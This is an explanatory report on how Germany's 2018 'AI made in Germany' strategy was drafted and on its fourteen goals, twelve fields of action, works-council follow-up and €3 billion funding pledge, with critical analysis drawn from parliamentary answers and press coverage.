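# Germany's 2018 artificial intelligence strategy, "AI made in Germany": drafting and goals

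## How the strategy was drafted, May to November 2018

Germany's *Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz* (Artificial Intelligence Strategy) is the federal government's first national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). Chancellor Angela Merkel's cabinet adopted it on 15 November 2018 under the slogan "AI made in Germany". The government set fourteen goals and grouped its measures into twelve policy areas, or "fields of action". The strategy's two best-known pledges were about €3 billion of federal money by 2025 and at least 100 additional professorships.

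The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) uses "AI" to mean what researchers call "weak" AI, or systems that solve specific problems with methods from mathematics and computer science. This includes machine learning, robotics and the older expert systems. The strategy does not cover "strong" AI, which would match or exceed human intellectual abilities.

### The ministries, the Länder and the models abroad

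Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) had governed together since March 2018, and their coalition agreement already covered AI. The FDP, a liberal opposition party, recalled the agreement's terms in written parliamentary questions to the government, which appear with the answers in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zukunft des geplanten deutsch-französischen Zentrums für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018). According to this document, the coalition partners had agreed to make Germany a world-leading location for AI research. They also wanted a national research consortium and, together with France, a publicly run AI centre.

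Three ministries shared the lead: Education and Research under Anja Karliczek (CDU), Economic Affairs and Energy under Peter Altmaier (CDU), and Labour and Social Affairs under Hubertus Heil (SPD). Each minister issued a statement when the strategy was adopted, and the government website de.digital published all three. Altmaier emphasised competitiveness and wanted to send AI instructors to small and medium-sized firms and build a data infrastructure that could keep pace with the large platforms. Karliczek emphasised talent, which to her meant stronger teaching and research at universities and research centres with an international profile. Heil asked for at least as much investment in people as in technology, with further training and a say for employees when their firms introduce AI. These press statements date from the end of the process and don't show what the ministries argued about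 during drafting. They do match the division of responsibilities among the ministries, and the strategy's twelve fields accommodate all three ministers' priorities.

Germany's 16 federal states, the Länder, are responsible for schools and universities, so the strategy's promises of professorships and better AI teaching depend on governments that the federal government does not control. The Greens asked how far the federal government had coordinated the text with the Länder. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schwerpunkte und stringente Umsetzung der Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz der Bundesregierung* (2019), the ministry of research replied that there had been no coordination because this was a strategy of the federal government, and that talks with the Länder would follow as the ministries carried out the measures. Yet according to the strategy, action on education and training must come primarily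 from the Länder and from employers and unions.

Other governments had moved earlier. France had set aside €1.5 billion for AI projects, research and start-ups, and an FDP motion in the Deutscher Bundestag (2018) praised the French plan for its clarity and for putting one person in charge. Opposition deputies pointed to Finland as well as France. The European Union had just presented its own umbrella strategy and was preparing a coordinated plan with the member states. Such comparisons were common in Berlin that autumn. *Vergleich nationaler Strategien zur Förderung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018), from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation close to the CDU, surveyed the AI strategies of the major economies to enrich the German debate.

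In a reply to the party The Left dated 5 November, the government said it had examined existing foreign strategies to see where Germany stood but had not coordinated its own with any other state (Deutscher Bundestag, *Erarbeitung einer KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung*, 2018). The European Commission's high-level expert group on AI, which was then writing ethical guidelines for the EU, also took no part in the drafting. The government said it would consider involving the group later, in measures planned jointly with European institutions.

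### From the spring to the key points paper

Early in the legislative term the government had promised a "Masterplan KI" by autumn 2018. In May the innovation economist Dietmar Harhoff and three co-authors published the first full outline for a national AI strategy through Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank. On 29 May Merkel invited experts to a hearing at the Chancellery. A new cabinet committee on digitalisation first met on 27 June, with the strategy on its agenda.

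Three weeks later, on 18 July, the cabinet adopted the key points paper (*Eckpunkte*), a twelve-page outline from which the ministries were to develop the full text. In it the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2018) listed its sources: recommendations from a March 2017 expert forum on autonomous systems, the Chancellor's hearing, and preparatory work in the ministries. The list is explicitly incomplete and does not include Harhoff's outline. The government also said it would hold more expert hearings, consult nationwide associations, organisations and institutions, finish the strategy by the end of November and present it at the Digital Summit in Nuremberg.

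The July outline was already close to the final strategy in structure, with thirteen goals and twelve fields of action. The coalition agreement had called for a world-leading location for AI research. The outline added development and application, and named the rapid transfer of research into products as the main way to get there. In it, the government acknowledged more openly than it would in November that American and Asian firms had gained worldwide dominance in linking user data, which gave them an advantage in AI. The government placed its hopes instead in data from factories, logistics and company processes, where it believed that competition was only beginning and that Germany's large manufacturing sector gave the country a favourable start.

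Fanta and Kurz (2018) were critical in *Eckpunkte für neue KI-Strategie*, written on the day of publication. They said that wanting to be number one made a good headline, especially on such a hyped subject and so close to the summer news lull. They argued that the government was promoting the benefits of AI mainly for German business, and that it meant to hand over public data for commercial use to that end. The criticism about data is partly right. The government did promise to open public and scientific data more widely and to allow their economic use, but the same sentence also mentioned use for the common good. The government had few concrete plans yet for keeping this promise. When The Left asked in the autumn whether it would change the law that exempts research data from the duty to publish open data, the government referred to a future evaluation of that law.

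The paper does not cover military uses of AI. The Left also asked about this and learned that the Ministry of Defence had contributed when the ministries agreed on the outline, but had no separate AI strategy.

### Forums, consultation and Roland Berger

Between July and the end of September the lead ministries gathered opinions through six expert forums and an online consultation. They hired the consultancy Roland Berger to help with both, the only private contractor involved in the drafting. Ulrich Nußbaum, a state secretary in the economics ministry, described the contract to the Deutscher Bundestag (2018) on 2 October. The firm ran the consultation, which included setting up the online tool, helping with the invitations and processing the replies. It also prepared, conducted and wrote up the forums, and gave some support on their content to the ministries' specifications. Finally, it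 condensed the results for the ministries to work into the strategy. Seven employees worked on the contract, which was to end on 19 October.

Petra Sitte, the deputy from The Left who had asked, also wanted to know the fee. Nußbaum declined to name it in public. He argued that competitors who knew the price, the tasks and the number of staff could work out how the firm calculates its bids and use that against it in later tenders. The government classified the figure as confidential and deposited it in the parliament's secure reading room, where deputies may look at it. Nothing in Nußbaum's description suggests that Roland Berger wrote the strategy, but the ministries drafted from the firm's summary of what others had said, and summarising can shift emphasis. The government published the individual comments online, so outsiders can check for such shifts.

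The government released the names of the forum participants only after Anna Christmann, a Green deputy, asked for them. She also asked why it had not published them unprompted. Michael Meister, parliamentary state secretary in the research ministry, provided full lists on 20 September but did not answer her second question (Deutscher Bundestag, 2018). The forums dealt with research, transfer and start-ups, mobility, health and care, the world of work, and production. The lists have 91 entries in total, with the fewest in the research forum (ten) and the most in the mobility forum (21).

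Companies and research institutes filled nearly all the seats in the six forums. In the production forum, 11 of the 17 participants came from companies, among them Siemens, IBM, Trumpf and Festo, and the other six came from research institutes and universities. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a public-private institute, had someone in four forums, and the Fraunhofer institutes for applied research had someone in five. The trade union confederation DGB and the union IG Metall each had one seat, both in the forum on work. That forum also included AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making, and an official from the federal data protection commissioner's office. No consumer association appears on any of the participant lists. The health forum had medical technology firms, start-ups and professors, but no patients' organisation or health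 insurer.

The absent groups may still have been heard, since some of them could write in. The government invited many nationwide associations, organisations and institutions to take part in the online consultation. One of them, the BVDW (2018), a federation of firms with digital business models, commented on the fields of action in the July paper. The government counted 109 comments by the close of the consultation on 30 September. In the foreword to the strategy, it called this a comprehensive public consultation. The results were public in that anyone could read them, but the government did not invite individual citizens, local initiatives or regional bodies to comment.

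The contributors' views are known mostly from the German Federal Government's own summary. The government reported that the comments were broadly in line with the goals of the July paper. A large majority preferred a broad, decentralised approach to research over concentrating money in one place, and contributors agreed that Germany needed both basic research and industry-specific work. Many asked for European cooperation, and some called for more research into how to assess algorithms and make them understandable. Contributors disagreed about regulation. Some feared that too many rules would hold AI back, while others asked for rules on decisions that the people affected cannot understand.

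The same body wrote the draft and the digest, so it was likely to find support for the draft. Still, the approval of decentralisation is plausible given who took part. Universities, Fraunhofer institutes and regional clusters all stood to gain from a network of many centres, and few of them would have been the obvious choice for a single centre.

### October: the Franco-German centre and the Data Ethics Commission

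The question of a single site also arose, more sharply, over the centre that the coalition had wanted to build with France. On 1 October the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* reported on talks in late September between the Chancellery, three ministries and the premiers of all 16 Länder. According to the article, which the FDP quoted in its questions, a virtual network would replace the physical centre because even agreeing on a German location had proved too difficult. Achim Berg, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, was sobered, and complained in the same article that nothing was moving and everyone was simply sitting the matter out.

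The government told the FDP in the Bundestag that it had never searched for a site, so no search could have failed, and that it had chosen a network together with the French. The July paper partly supports this account. More than two months before the talks with the premiers, it mentioned only a Franco-German research and innovation network that would build on existing institutions. Whatever the reason, the government had by then scaled back the promise in the coalition agreement. Berg's impatience with the timetable is easier to share, since six months after the coalition took office the ministries had a twelve-page outline and many comments.

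Also in October, a second advisory body, the Data Ethics Commission, asked for two additions to the strategy. The federal government had appointed the commission to develop ethical standards and guidelines for data, algorithms and AI, and it had begun work only in September. It asked for a new objective of respecting ethical and legal principles, rooted in Germany's liberal democracy, throughout the development and use of AI. It also asked for a new field of action on people's ability to understand the information society and reflect on it critically.

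The government adopted the objective almost unchanged. The July goals mention European values such as human dignity, privacy and equal treatment, but not the whole process of development and use. In the November text, the government commits itself to "ethical and legal principles consistent with our liberal democratic constitutional system" throughout that process, and two goals later it promises to demand that others comply with such principles. The government did not add the proposed field of action. The number of fields stayed at twelve, and the proposal appeared in a text box in field 11, on national and international networking. This was probably because a field of action needs measures, a ministry to run them and a share of the budget, none of which is needed to add a sentence to the goals.

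### From the July text to the November text

Roland Berger's contract ended on 19 October, and the cabinet adopted the strategy 27 days later. In that time the ministries expanded the text from twelve pages to more than forty. Most of the added text covers measures, while the goals changed less.

| Subject | Key points paper, July | Strategy, November (English version) |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Thirteen in a single list | Fourteen under three headings, all of equal rank |
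| Germany's place | "weltweit führenden Standort" (world-leading location) | "a leading centre" |
| Risks | Minimise risks from change, make systems checkable, stop impermissible discrimination | No direct counterpart among the goals |
| Personal data | Use German data for society, the environment, business and the state | The same, with strict respect for data security and control over one's own data |
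| Data Ethics Commission | Take up its recommendations in drafting and implementation | Take them into account in implementation |
| Sustainability; culture and media | No separate goals | One new goal for each |

The three headings are competitiveness, responsible use for the good of society, and the integration of AI into society through dialogue and political measures. They make a loose list of goals easier to read and place the concerns of the labour ministry and the ethicists visibly beside those of industry. The government stated explicitly that it was not ranking the goals.

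The change from "world-leading" to "leading" is weak evidence that the government had lowered its ambitions, even though it also dropped the word "weltweit" ("worldwide") when it summarised the strategy in German for the FDP at the end of November. The English text still contains the aim of "leading global excellence" in research, development and application, and the aim of becoming a world leader in AI research and in AI for industrial production. Altmaier spoke of becoming a global leader in his statement on the strategy's adoption. Two days before the adoption, according to the German Federal Government's *AI – a brand for Germany*, Merkel told the news site t-online that Germany and Europe must in future be the leaders in AI.

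Dropping the sentence on discrimination was a more substantial change. In July the government's goals had included checkable systems and the prevention of impermissible discrimination. The corresponding goal in November was to create value from AI and develop its benefits for citizens. Explainable systems remained in the strategy as a research topic, and the new commitment to legal principles covered discrimination by implication, since German law forbids much of it. However, it is harder to check whether a general principle has been followed than whether a named harm has been prevented. The government also removed the admission about American and Asian firms from its description of the starting position, where it now called Germany "extremely well-positioned".

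The Data Ethics Commission had little to offer the drafters beyond its two requests in October, because its final report was not due until autumn 2019. The Bundestag's study commission on AI had also only just begun its work. The government had set up the first body and the Bundestag the second to think through the social consequences of AI, but the strategy was finished before either had reported. The government therefore called the strategy a framework and announced that it would develop the text further at the beginning of 2020.

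The cabinet adopted the strategy at a retreat in Potsdam on 15 November, on a joint proposal by Altmaier, Karliczek and Heil. This was two weeks before the deadline the ministers had set in July. The detailed presentation followed at the Digital Summit in Nuremberg on 3 and 4 December.

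## The goals and the twelve fields of action

### Three goals of equal rank

The strategy groups its fourteen goals under three headings, which the German Federal Government ranked equally. Seven goals come under competitiveness: the quality of German AI, its use in industry, research, value creation, data, fast networks and IT security. Three come under responsible use for the good of society: ethical and legal principles, a European model for data-based business, and awareness of legal limits among developers and users. Four come under anchoring AI in society: people-centred workplaces, social participation, the United Nations' sustainable development goals, and diversity in culture and the media.

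"AI made in Germany" appears in the first of the fourteen goals, where the government says it "is to become a globally recognised quality mark". The phrase is modelled on the old manufacturing label "Made in Germany", which DW's *Germany tries to catch up on AI* (2018) traced back to products such as the diesel engine and the Bunsen burner. A quality mark needs criteria and someone to check them, but the government supplied neither. It came closest in field 9, on regulation, where it calls for "ethics by, in and for design", meaning attention to ethics at every stage from research to the monitoring of finished systems. But it calls this approach the hallmark of "AI made in Europe".

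The Greens asked whether the German and European labels contradicted each other. In its reply, which the Deutscher Bundestag printed in February 2019, the research ministry said they did not. It argued that stronger AI in Germany also makes Europe more competitive, and that Germany needs a strong position of its own to help shape European policy. This argument works as industrial policy, but a buyer still wouldn't know what a German label would guarantee beyond a European one, especially as the main rules on personal data already applied across the EU.

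### Why only "weak" AI

The German Federal Government justified the limit to "weak" AI only by saying that it was interested in solving specific problems. Besides machine learning, robotics and expert systems, its list of methods includes automated proof and human-machine interaction through language, images or gestures. The list suits a country with a large manufacturing sector and three decades of publicly supported AI research, because it gives robots and expert systems the same standing as machine learning. The drawback is that none of the twelve fields deals with systems that might match people across most kinds of work.

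In field 6, on training, the government wrote that "humans will always be superior to technical systems" in creativity, critical thinking, emotional intelligence and cooperation, and concluded that schools and training courses should make more room for social and creative skills. It offered no evidence for "always", even though in field 1 it had called it impossible to predict reliably how AI research would develop even over the next few years. Teaching creative skills may still be sensible, but the assumption that humans will always be better at them is a poor reason for it.

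### The twelve fields and their most concrete measures

The table sets the most concrete promise in each field beside something that the German Federal Government wanted only to examine, consider or explore.

| Field of action | Most concrete promise | Only under consideration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research | A national network of at least twelve centres and application hubs | How far public bodies can supply data for research on anonymisation |
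| 2. Innovation competitions and European clusters | A European cluster to fund joint research projects for five years | A large AI project with other EU states under special state-aid rules |
| 3. Transfer to business | "AI trainers" to contact at least 1,000 companies a year | Shared platforms for projects across companies and institutes |
| 4. Start-ups | Twice as much money in 2019 for EXIST, a programme for founders from universities | More money for EXIST from 2020 |
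| 5. Work and labour market | A German AI observatory | Ways of auditing AI that companies use; a law on employees' data |
| 6. Training and skilled labour | Federal money for digital equipment in schools, after a change to the constitution | Wider use of "learning factories", school laboratories equipped like industrial plants |
| 7. Public administration and security | More open government data, with openness as the default | A federal open data platform |
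| 8. Data | A round table with data protection authorities and business associations to write joint guidelines | A national data infrastructure with a cloud platform |
| 9. Regulation | A change to copyright law to ease text and data mining for machine learning | Public or private bodies to audit algorithmic decisions |
| 10. Standards | A roadmap for AI standards with DIN, the German standards institute | Money for experts from small firms to attend standards meetings |
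| 11. National and international networking | Early German input to the EU's coordinated AI plan | Joint guidelines with other leading economies, "if possible" |
| 12. Dialogue with society | A Digital Work and Society Future Fund for public debate, education and citizens' laboratories | None |

The network of centres was the main structural promise. The government argued that a single centre would not suit Germany because its AI researchers and users were spread across the whole country. In its reply to the Greens, the research ministry counted seven existing centres: four for machine learning, two for big data, and the DFKI. By that count, more than half of the planned twelve centres already existed less than three months after the strategy's adoption, so the strategy started from them rather than creating them. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des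 Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2019), CDU/CSU deputies counted differently in committee, with four centres for basic research and eight more for transfer to business. The Greens had asked where the number twelve came from, but the ministry did not explain it.

A year after adopting the strategy, the government reported on its progress in *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie*. An international panel had approved the existing centres' expansion plans, and the government was to double their funding by 2022. The report does not mention the target of twelve centres.

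In Field 1 the government also promised 50 flagship applications to protect the environment, the climate and natural resources. In February 2019 the ministries were still negotiating over money and could not say how much these applications would receive. By November the environment ministry had a funding scheme for them, but the one-year report gives no number of projects. The government also promised research on explainable AI in this field. It reasoned that users and affected people often cannot tell how a system reached a decision, and that a system must make this clear to earn trust and meet legal requirements. When the Greens asked how much it would spend on this research, the government named no sum.

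The AI trainers, advisers from publicly funded centres who visit small and medium-sized firms, started faster. The government had promised at least 20 for 2019 and said that 33 had been at work since June. The target of 1,000 contacts a year is easy to check but modest. The AfD, a right-wing opposition party, wanted 10,000. Both targets measure contacts rather than how many firms go on to use AI.

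The observatory was to study how AI spreads and how it affects work and society. The government planned to open it in 2019, then moved the date to March 2020. In the same field of action, the government supported France's proposal for an "IPCC for AI", a counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that would monitor the development of AI worldwide, including job losses in developing countries. It committed no money to this support and set no timetable. By November 2019 it was contributing to the Global Partnership on AI, a Canadian and French initiative that gave an expert body a similar task.

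### Promises to act and promises to examine

The German Federal Government could keep a promise to examine a measure without ever adopting it. In field 9, for example, it wrote that it was examining whether to set up or expand public agencies or private institutions to check algorithmic decisions for misuse, discrimination and harm to society. Companies might have to disclose every element of a decision process to these bodies, except trade secrets. This would have been one of the most far-reaching measures in the strategy. A year later, the Data Ethics Commission had recommended regulation graded by risk, and the government announced that it would examine the recommendations.

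The strategy's summary makes some firmer commitments than the detailed sections do, so it is not always clear what the government was promising. In the summary, the government says it "will progress the establishment" of a data infrastructure with a cloud platform, but in field 8 it will only "consider" one. It also promises money in the summary for "innovation spaces" where companies and their staff try out AI, but in field 5 it is still examining whether to issue funding guidelines for them.

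In October 2019, as a result of these two examinations, the economics and research ministries presented the concept for GAIA-X, a European data infrastructure, and the labour ministry extended its funding guidelines for innovation spaces to AI.

The European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also overstates one of the commitments. It lists a law on employees' data among Germany's first steps towards a legal framework for AI, but the government had said only that it was exploring the possibility of such a law.

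### One promise followed up: works councils

Employees elect works councils to represent them within a company. In field 5, the German Federal Government wanted to "safeguard and codify the rights of works councils" when companies introduce and use AI, and it named the provisions of the Works Constitution Act that it would change or build on. It followed up in spring 2021 with a bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Betriebsratswahlen und der Betriebsratsarbeit* (Bundesregierung, 2021), which cites the cabinet decision of 15 November 2018 as background.

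| Subject | Promise of 2018 | Bill of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | Employer and works council may agree to consult an IT expert on systems that monitor staff, which fall under section 87(1) no. 6 | Section 80(3): an expert counts as necessary whenever the council must assess AI in order to do its work |
| Planning of work | Clarify that section 90 covers the use or planned use of AI | Section 90(1) no. 3: add the use of AI to the list of plans that the section covers |
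| Selection of staff | Clarify that the council's say over selection criteria under section 95 also applies when AI is used | Section 95(2a): the council keeps its rights when AI helps to draw up the selection guidelines |

The law took effect on 18 June 2021, two years and seven months after the strategy. *Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz*, a guide to the law by Germany's trade union confederation (DGB), covers the same three subjects. The bill went further than the promise on experts. A works council no longer has to show that it needs an expert, and the rule covers any AI that the council must assess, whether or not the system monitors staff.

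The other two changes mostly confirm that existing rights also apply to AI. Section 90 gives a works council the right to be informed and consulted, which is much weaker than a veto. The DGB therefore welcomed the easier access to experts but called the law at most a small step. It wanted a compulsory right of co-determination over how a company introduces AI, so that the employer could not go ahead without the council.

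Employers had a different complaint. The Bavarian retailers' association (Handelsverband Bayern) warned in its *Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz (BRMG) Leitfaden für die Praxis* (2021) that the new rights concerning AI created legal uncertainty. The government had wanted more legal clarity, but its amendments use the term "artificial intelligence" without defining it, which probably causes some of the uncertainty.

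The law also applies only to workplaces that have a works council. According to the Bundesregierung, 9 per cent of eligible workplaces in western Germany and 10 per cent in the east had one in 2019. Large companies are more likely to have one, so the share of employees represented was higher, at about 41 per cent in the west and 36 per cent in the east. The government kept its promise, but it had promised mainly to clarify the law, and most employees have no works council to use the clarified rights.

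### How the final text was received

Achim Berg welcomed the strategy on behalf of Bitkom on the eve of its adoption. Bitkom (2018) called the planned professorships a strong signal but the funding far too low. Berg also argued that putting billions into basic research would help nobody if companies were then forbidden to use the results, and that the government had left too many questions about this unanswered. His complaint is understandable, because many of the legal measures in fields 8 and 9 were still under review.

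Research organisations were less critical. In *Helmholtz begrüßt die neue Strategie der Bundesregierung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018), the Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft, an association of 18 large publicly funded research centres, praised the networked centres, the new professorships and the attention to data-intensive research facilities. Its president, Otmar Wiestler, called such facilities hotspots of AI development. Helmholtz was already investing in its own AI network, so the government was proposing to support work much like what Helmholtz already did.

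Press coverage was less enthusiastic. DW summarized the experts' view of the strategy as a good start, but not enough. Michael Feindt, founder of the retail software company Blue Yonder, told DW that nobody should expect Germany to suddenly become a world leader. Aljoscha Burchardt of the DFKI noted that the parties all saw AI as a driver of progress, while the public feared for its jobs and data.

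In the consultation before the final text, civil-society groups opposed publicity meant only to make people accept AI and wanted a part in shaping it, according to the government's report. The final text provides for some publicity and some participation. It includes a communications strategy, partly intended to improve Germany's image in AI, and the Future Fund, which was to support citizens' laboratories and local projects. The one-year report does not list the fund, but it announces a project for April 2020 to help civil society build and use AI for the common good.

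The Bundestag's research committee debated the strategy on 12 December 2018. The FDP called it a jumble of ministerial papers without performance indicators and said it lacked an analysis of strengths and weaknesses like Finland's. The AfD welcomed it but called it a staid list of demands with no great vision. The Left saw no common thread and rejected the aim of leading the world, arguing that every country with a strategy had the same aim and that global problems called for cooperation. The governing parties defended the strategy. The CDU/CSU called it a living document, and the SPD said the twelve centres and the other measures were a clear plan for carrying it out, according to the Bundestag's record of the debate.

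### The dispute over priorities, deadlines and indicators

The Greens criticized the strategy most fully in their parliamentary question of December 2018. They accepted much of its description of the challenges, but argued that a strategy must choose priorities, set goals with dates and name indicators for measuring progress, and that this one mostly expressed hopes and intentions. They feared that the government would repeat the failures of its predecessor's Digital Agenda. They also objected that the strategy gave ecology only a minor part, whereas France had made it a priority, and that it did not mention the energy and resources AI consumes at all.

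In its reply, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, the government defended the lack of priorities among applications. It argued that AI was developing very fast and affected all sectors, so nobody could predict with confidence where it would matter most. Setting priorities would tend to narrow the options, so the government preferred to keep early-stage funding open to different technologies and uses. It did name mobility, industrial robotics, space and medical technology as areas that could benefit especially.

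The Greens overstated their criticism on ecology. The strategy mentions rising energy demand and scarce resources as risks, and it promises criteria for assessing the environmental impact of AI. The Greens were right, however, about the lack of action. When asked how it would reduce the energy and resources that AI uses, the government replied that it currently planned no specific measures. It cited a study's projection that German data centres would use 17 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 14, but did not know how much of this was due to AI. Some action followed in October 2019, when a federal competition for energy-efficient AI chips began, with eleven universities and research institutes taking part.

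The government's defence is a reasonable argument for funding several applications if nobody knows which will gain most, but it does not apply to deadlines and indicators. Setting a target year for the twelfth centre or the fiftieth flagship application would not have ruled out any line of research. The government was also able to give dates in the same reply: 2019 for the observatory, and the first quarter of that year for the funding guidelines of new advice centres in eastern Germany.

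The strategy contains numbers, as the coalition said, but most are for things the government would set up or fund, and it gives no date for the twelve centres or the 50 applications. In field 3, the government promised to measure regularly how many companies use AI and how much they earn from AI applications. Both would have been good indicators of whether the strategy worked, but the government set no target for either.

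The government opened its one-year report with figures it presented as good news. Germany ranked fifth in the world for scientific publications on AI, and the number of AI start-ups had risen by 62 per cent, with 214 counted in June 2019. The strategy had set no targets for publications or start-ups, so it was impossible to tell whether either result was better or worse than planned.

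## The €3 billion

In July 2018 the government planned to pay for every measure out of existing budget plans. In November, the day before the cabinet met, Reuters reported from a draft that the government had set aside around €3 billion for research and development (*Germany plans 3 billion in AI investment*, 2018). The adopted text said only that the government "intends to provide around €3 billion" up to and including 2025, and for the strategy as a whole rather than just for research and development. The only sum already allocated was €500 million from the 2019 budget, for 2019 "and the following years".

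### What the figure contained

The Greens asked how the €3 billion would be divided between years, and between new and existing measures. In its reply of February 2019, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the research ministry wrote that the division by year could begin only when the cabinet decided the main budget figures for 2020 to 2023, and that the rest would be decided in later budget rounds. The same applied to the division between new and existing measures, which the government had not decided when it announced the sum.

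The ministry named one component of the €3 billion, which was research money intended for a separate target of raising Germany's spending on research and development to 3.5 per cent of national output. The government confirmed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ein Jahr Strategie zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020) that research spending under the AI strategy also counted towards the 3.5 per cent. This is normal budgeting, but adding the two pledges together would count some of the money twice.

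In March 2019 the newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the finance ministry did not want to add to the first €500 million, and that the other €2.5 billion would have to come from reshuffling the budgets of the three lead ministries. The AfD asked the government to confirm this, and the Deutscher Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Verantwortung* (2019) contains the answer. By then the government had made provision for another €500 million for 2020 to 2023, besides the money in the 2019 budget. With this and the research money for the 3.5 per cent target, it said it could reach about €3 billion for 2018 to 2025.

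By September 2019, about €1 billion was identifiable in the budget plans, more than *Handelsblatt* had reported. The remaining €2 billion had to come from existing ministry programmes or from research money not yet assigned to AI. When the AfD asked directly whether ministries were repurposing existing funds, the government referred it to the same answer.

The answer also shows that the government counted from 2018, although only six weeks of that year remained when the cabinet adopted the strategy. Spread over eight years, €3 billion comes to €375 million a year. Over the seven years from 2019, it comes to about €429 million. Critics usually spoke of €500 million a year. The Greens took this figure from associations and the press, and Bitkom (2019) was still using it on the strategy's first anniversary. It would be right only if the spending had begun in 2020. More probably, people mistook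 the €500 million in the 2019 budget for the first of several yearly instalments, so that those who found the funding too small were overstating it.

### The 2019 budget

The €500 million for 2019 consisted of €50 million in expenditure, which ministries may pay out in the budget year itself, and €450 million in commitment authorisations. A commitment authorisation lets a ministry make binding promises in that year, such as approving a three-year research grant, that later budgets have to pay for. Both amounts were in a general section of the federal budget that belongs to no single ministry, and both were subject to a block (*Sperre*) until the ministries agreed on an overall plan for the money. In February 2019 they were still working on the plan.

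The lead ministries also had lines for AI in their own budgets, which the research ministry listed in its reply to the Greens.

| Ministry | Own budget lines for AI, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Education and Research (BMBF) | €61.5 million |
| Economic Affairs and Energy (BMWi) | €29.9 million |
| Labour and Social Affairs (BMAS) | €0.84 million |
| Total | about €92 million |

The research ministry held two thirds of this money and the labour ministry less than 1 per cent.

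Including the blocked €50 million, the strategy had about €142 million for its first full year. The government's announcement had included the figure of €500 million from the start, and nine tenths of it was permission to commit money for later years. *Germany earmarks £1bn for national 2019/20 AI funding*, a trade press article in RCR Wireless News, reported that the government had raised the limit for 2019 from €140 million to €500 million. The €142 million probably explains the article's lower figure.

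Bitkom's managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, made a similar mistake in November 2019 when he complained that the "modest" €500 million a year had so far had almost no effect. He was probably right about the effect, but the ministries had at most €50 million of additional money to pay out that year, and for part of the year they could not use any of it.

### Twelve ministries and one plan

The ministries agreed on their plan during 2019. According to the FDP, the first €500 million was then available until 2022 and spread over twelve ministries. *The German Federal Government takes AI seriously*, an article from the organiser of the Hannover Messe industrial trade fair, breaks the money down by purpose: about €230 million for bringing research into practical use, more than €190 million for research and young scientists, and some €55 million for social dialogue and participation, technology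 assessment, regulation and training.

The €55 million was 11 per cent of the total, far from the equal split between people and technology that Heil had asked for, and it also had to cover regulation. Support for young scientists is an investment in people too, but not the kind a labour minister usually means.

All of the additional money in the 2019 budget was project funding, as the government explained in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Regionale Verteilung der KI-Forschung in der außeruniversitären Forschungslandschaft*. Research organisations could receive it for particular projects, but it did not raise their basic grants. This let the ministries tie the money to specific aims, but institutes cannot easily create permanent posts with temporary grants.

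The FDP objected that the government had split an already small budget twelve ways. The government replied in January 2020 that the division suited a technology with uses in every policy area, and that the ministries coordinated their measures in regular meetings. Among the examples it gave, the finance ministry had about €10 million to test AI in budget procedures between 2019 and 2022. Over the same four years, the research ministry gave the university-based Centres of Excellence for AI in Berlin, Munich, Dortmund/Bonn, Dresden/Leipzig and Tübingen between €11 million and €16 million each, about €70 million in all. The DFKI received up to €5.5 million a year.

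Trying out AI in many public offices is a sensible use of small sums. The case for small sums is weaker in research, where the government wanted centres that could attract leading scientists from abroad. About €17.5 million a year for five centres is not much for that purpose. Complaints that the money was spread too thinly continued after the coalition left office. In August 2023 the KI Bundesverband, an industry association, urged the ministries in its *KIBV Statement KI Aktionsplan BMBF* (2023) to pool their funds for critical needs such as computing infrastructure instead of dividing them among many separate projects.

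The second instalment, in the 2020 budget, was about €508 million, again a mix of expenditure and commitment authorisations. The government said it would use it mainly to make more data available and get more use out of them.

### Would the money double?

In the strategy's summary, the government promised that its €3 billion would have a "leverage effect" on business, science and the Länder that would at least double the overall amount available, but it gave no calculation to support this.

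The AfD asked what the claim was based on. The government replied in September 2019 that the Länder also invest public money, and that public investment encourages private investment. Its one concrete reason was that companies must generally pay at least 50 per cent of the cost of federally subsidised research and development projects. It said the leverage could be regarded as assured in this area.

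The arithmetic is right for such projects, because if a company pays at least half, every federal euro brings in at least one more. But the rule covers companies, and much of the money was for universities, public institutes and social dialogue. If the entire €230 million for practical use in the 2019 plan went to companies on these terms and the rest brought in nothing, companies would add at least €230 million, for a total of €730 million. To reach €1 billion, the Länder, research bodies or companies would have to find another €270 million. This is only a rough test, since companies also take part in research projects, while some transfer measures, such as the workshops run by the AI trainers, cost them nothing.

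A company may also get federal funding for a project it would have paid for anyway. The subsidy then replaces private spending, and the total rises by less than the rule suggests. The government named no sums that the Länder had promised.

The government could not check the claim afterwards either. In a February 2024 answer, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zu den Investitionen der Bundesregierung in künstliche Intelligenz*, the government said it had no overall picture of private investment in AI in Germany, whether made or planned. The doubling is plausible for subsidised company projects but unproven for the full €3 billion.

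### Too little beside the United States and China?

The Greens said €3 billion looked impressive but was small compared with the enormous investments in the United States and China, and that it was unclear where and how the government meant to invest it. They also cited press criticism that American and Chinese technology companies were spending many times as much on research.

The research ministry replied that the €3 billion covered only the federal budget. It said a fair comparison would add the contributions of the Länder and the considerable spending of business, above all in the industries that use AI, where Germany is strong. It also said that state money could not replace business spending, and that a comparison with the United States must take into account that most federal money for AI there is in the defence budget.

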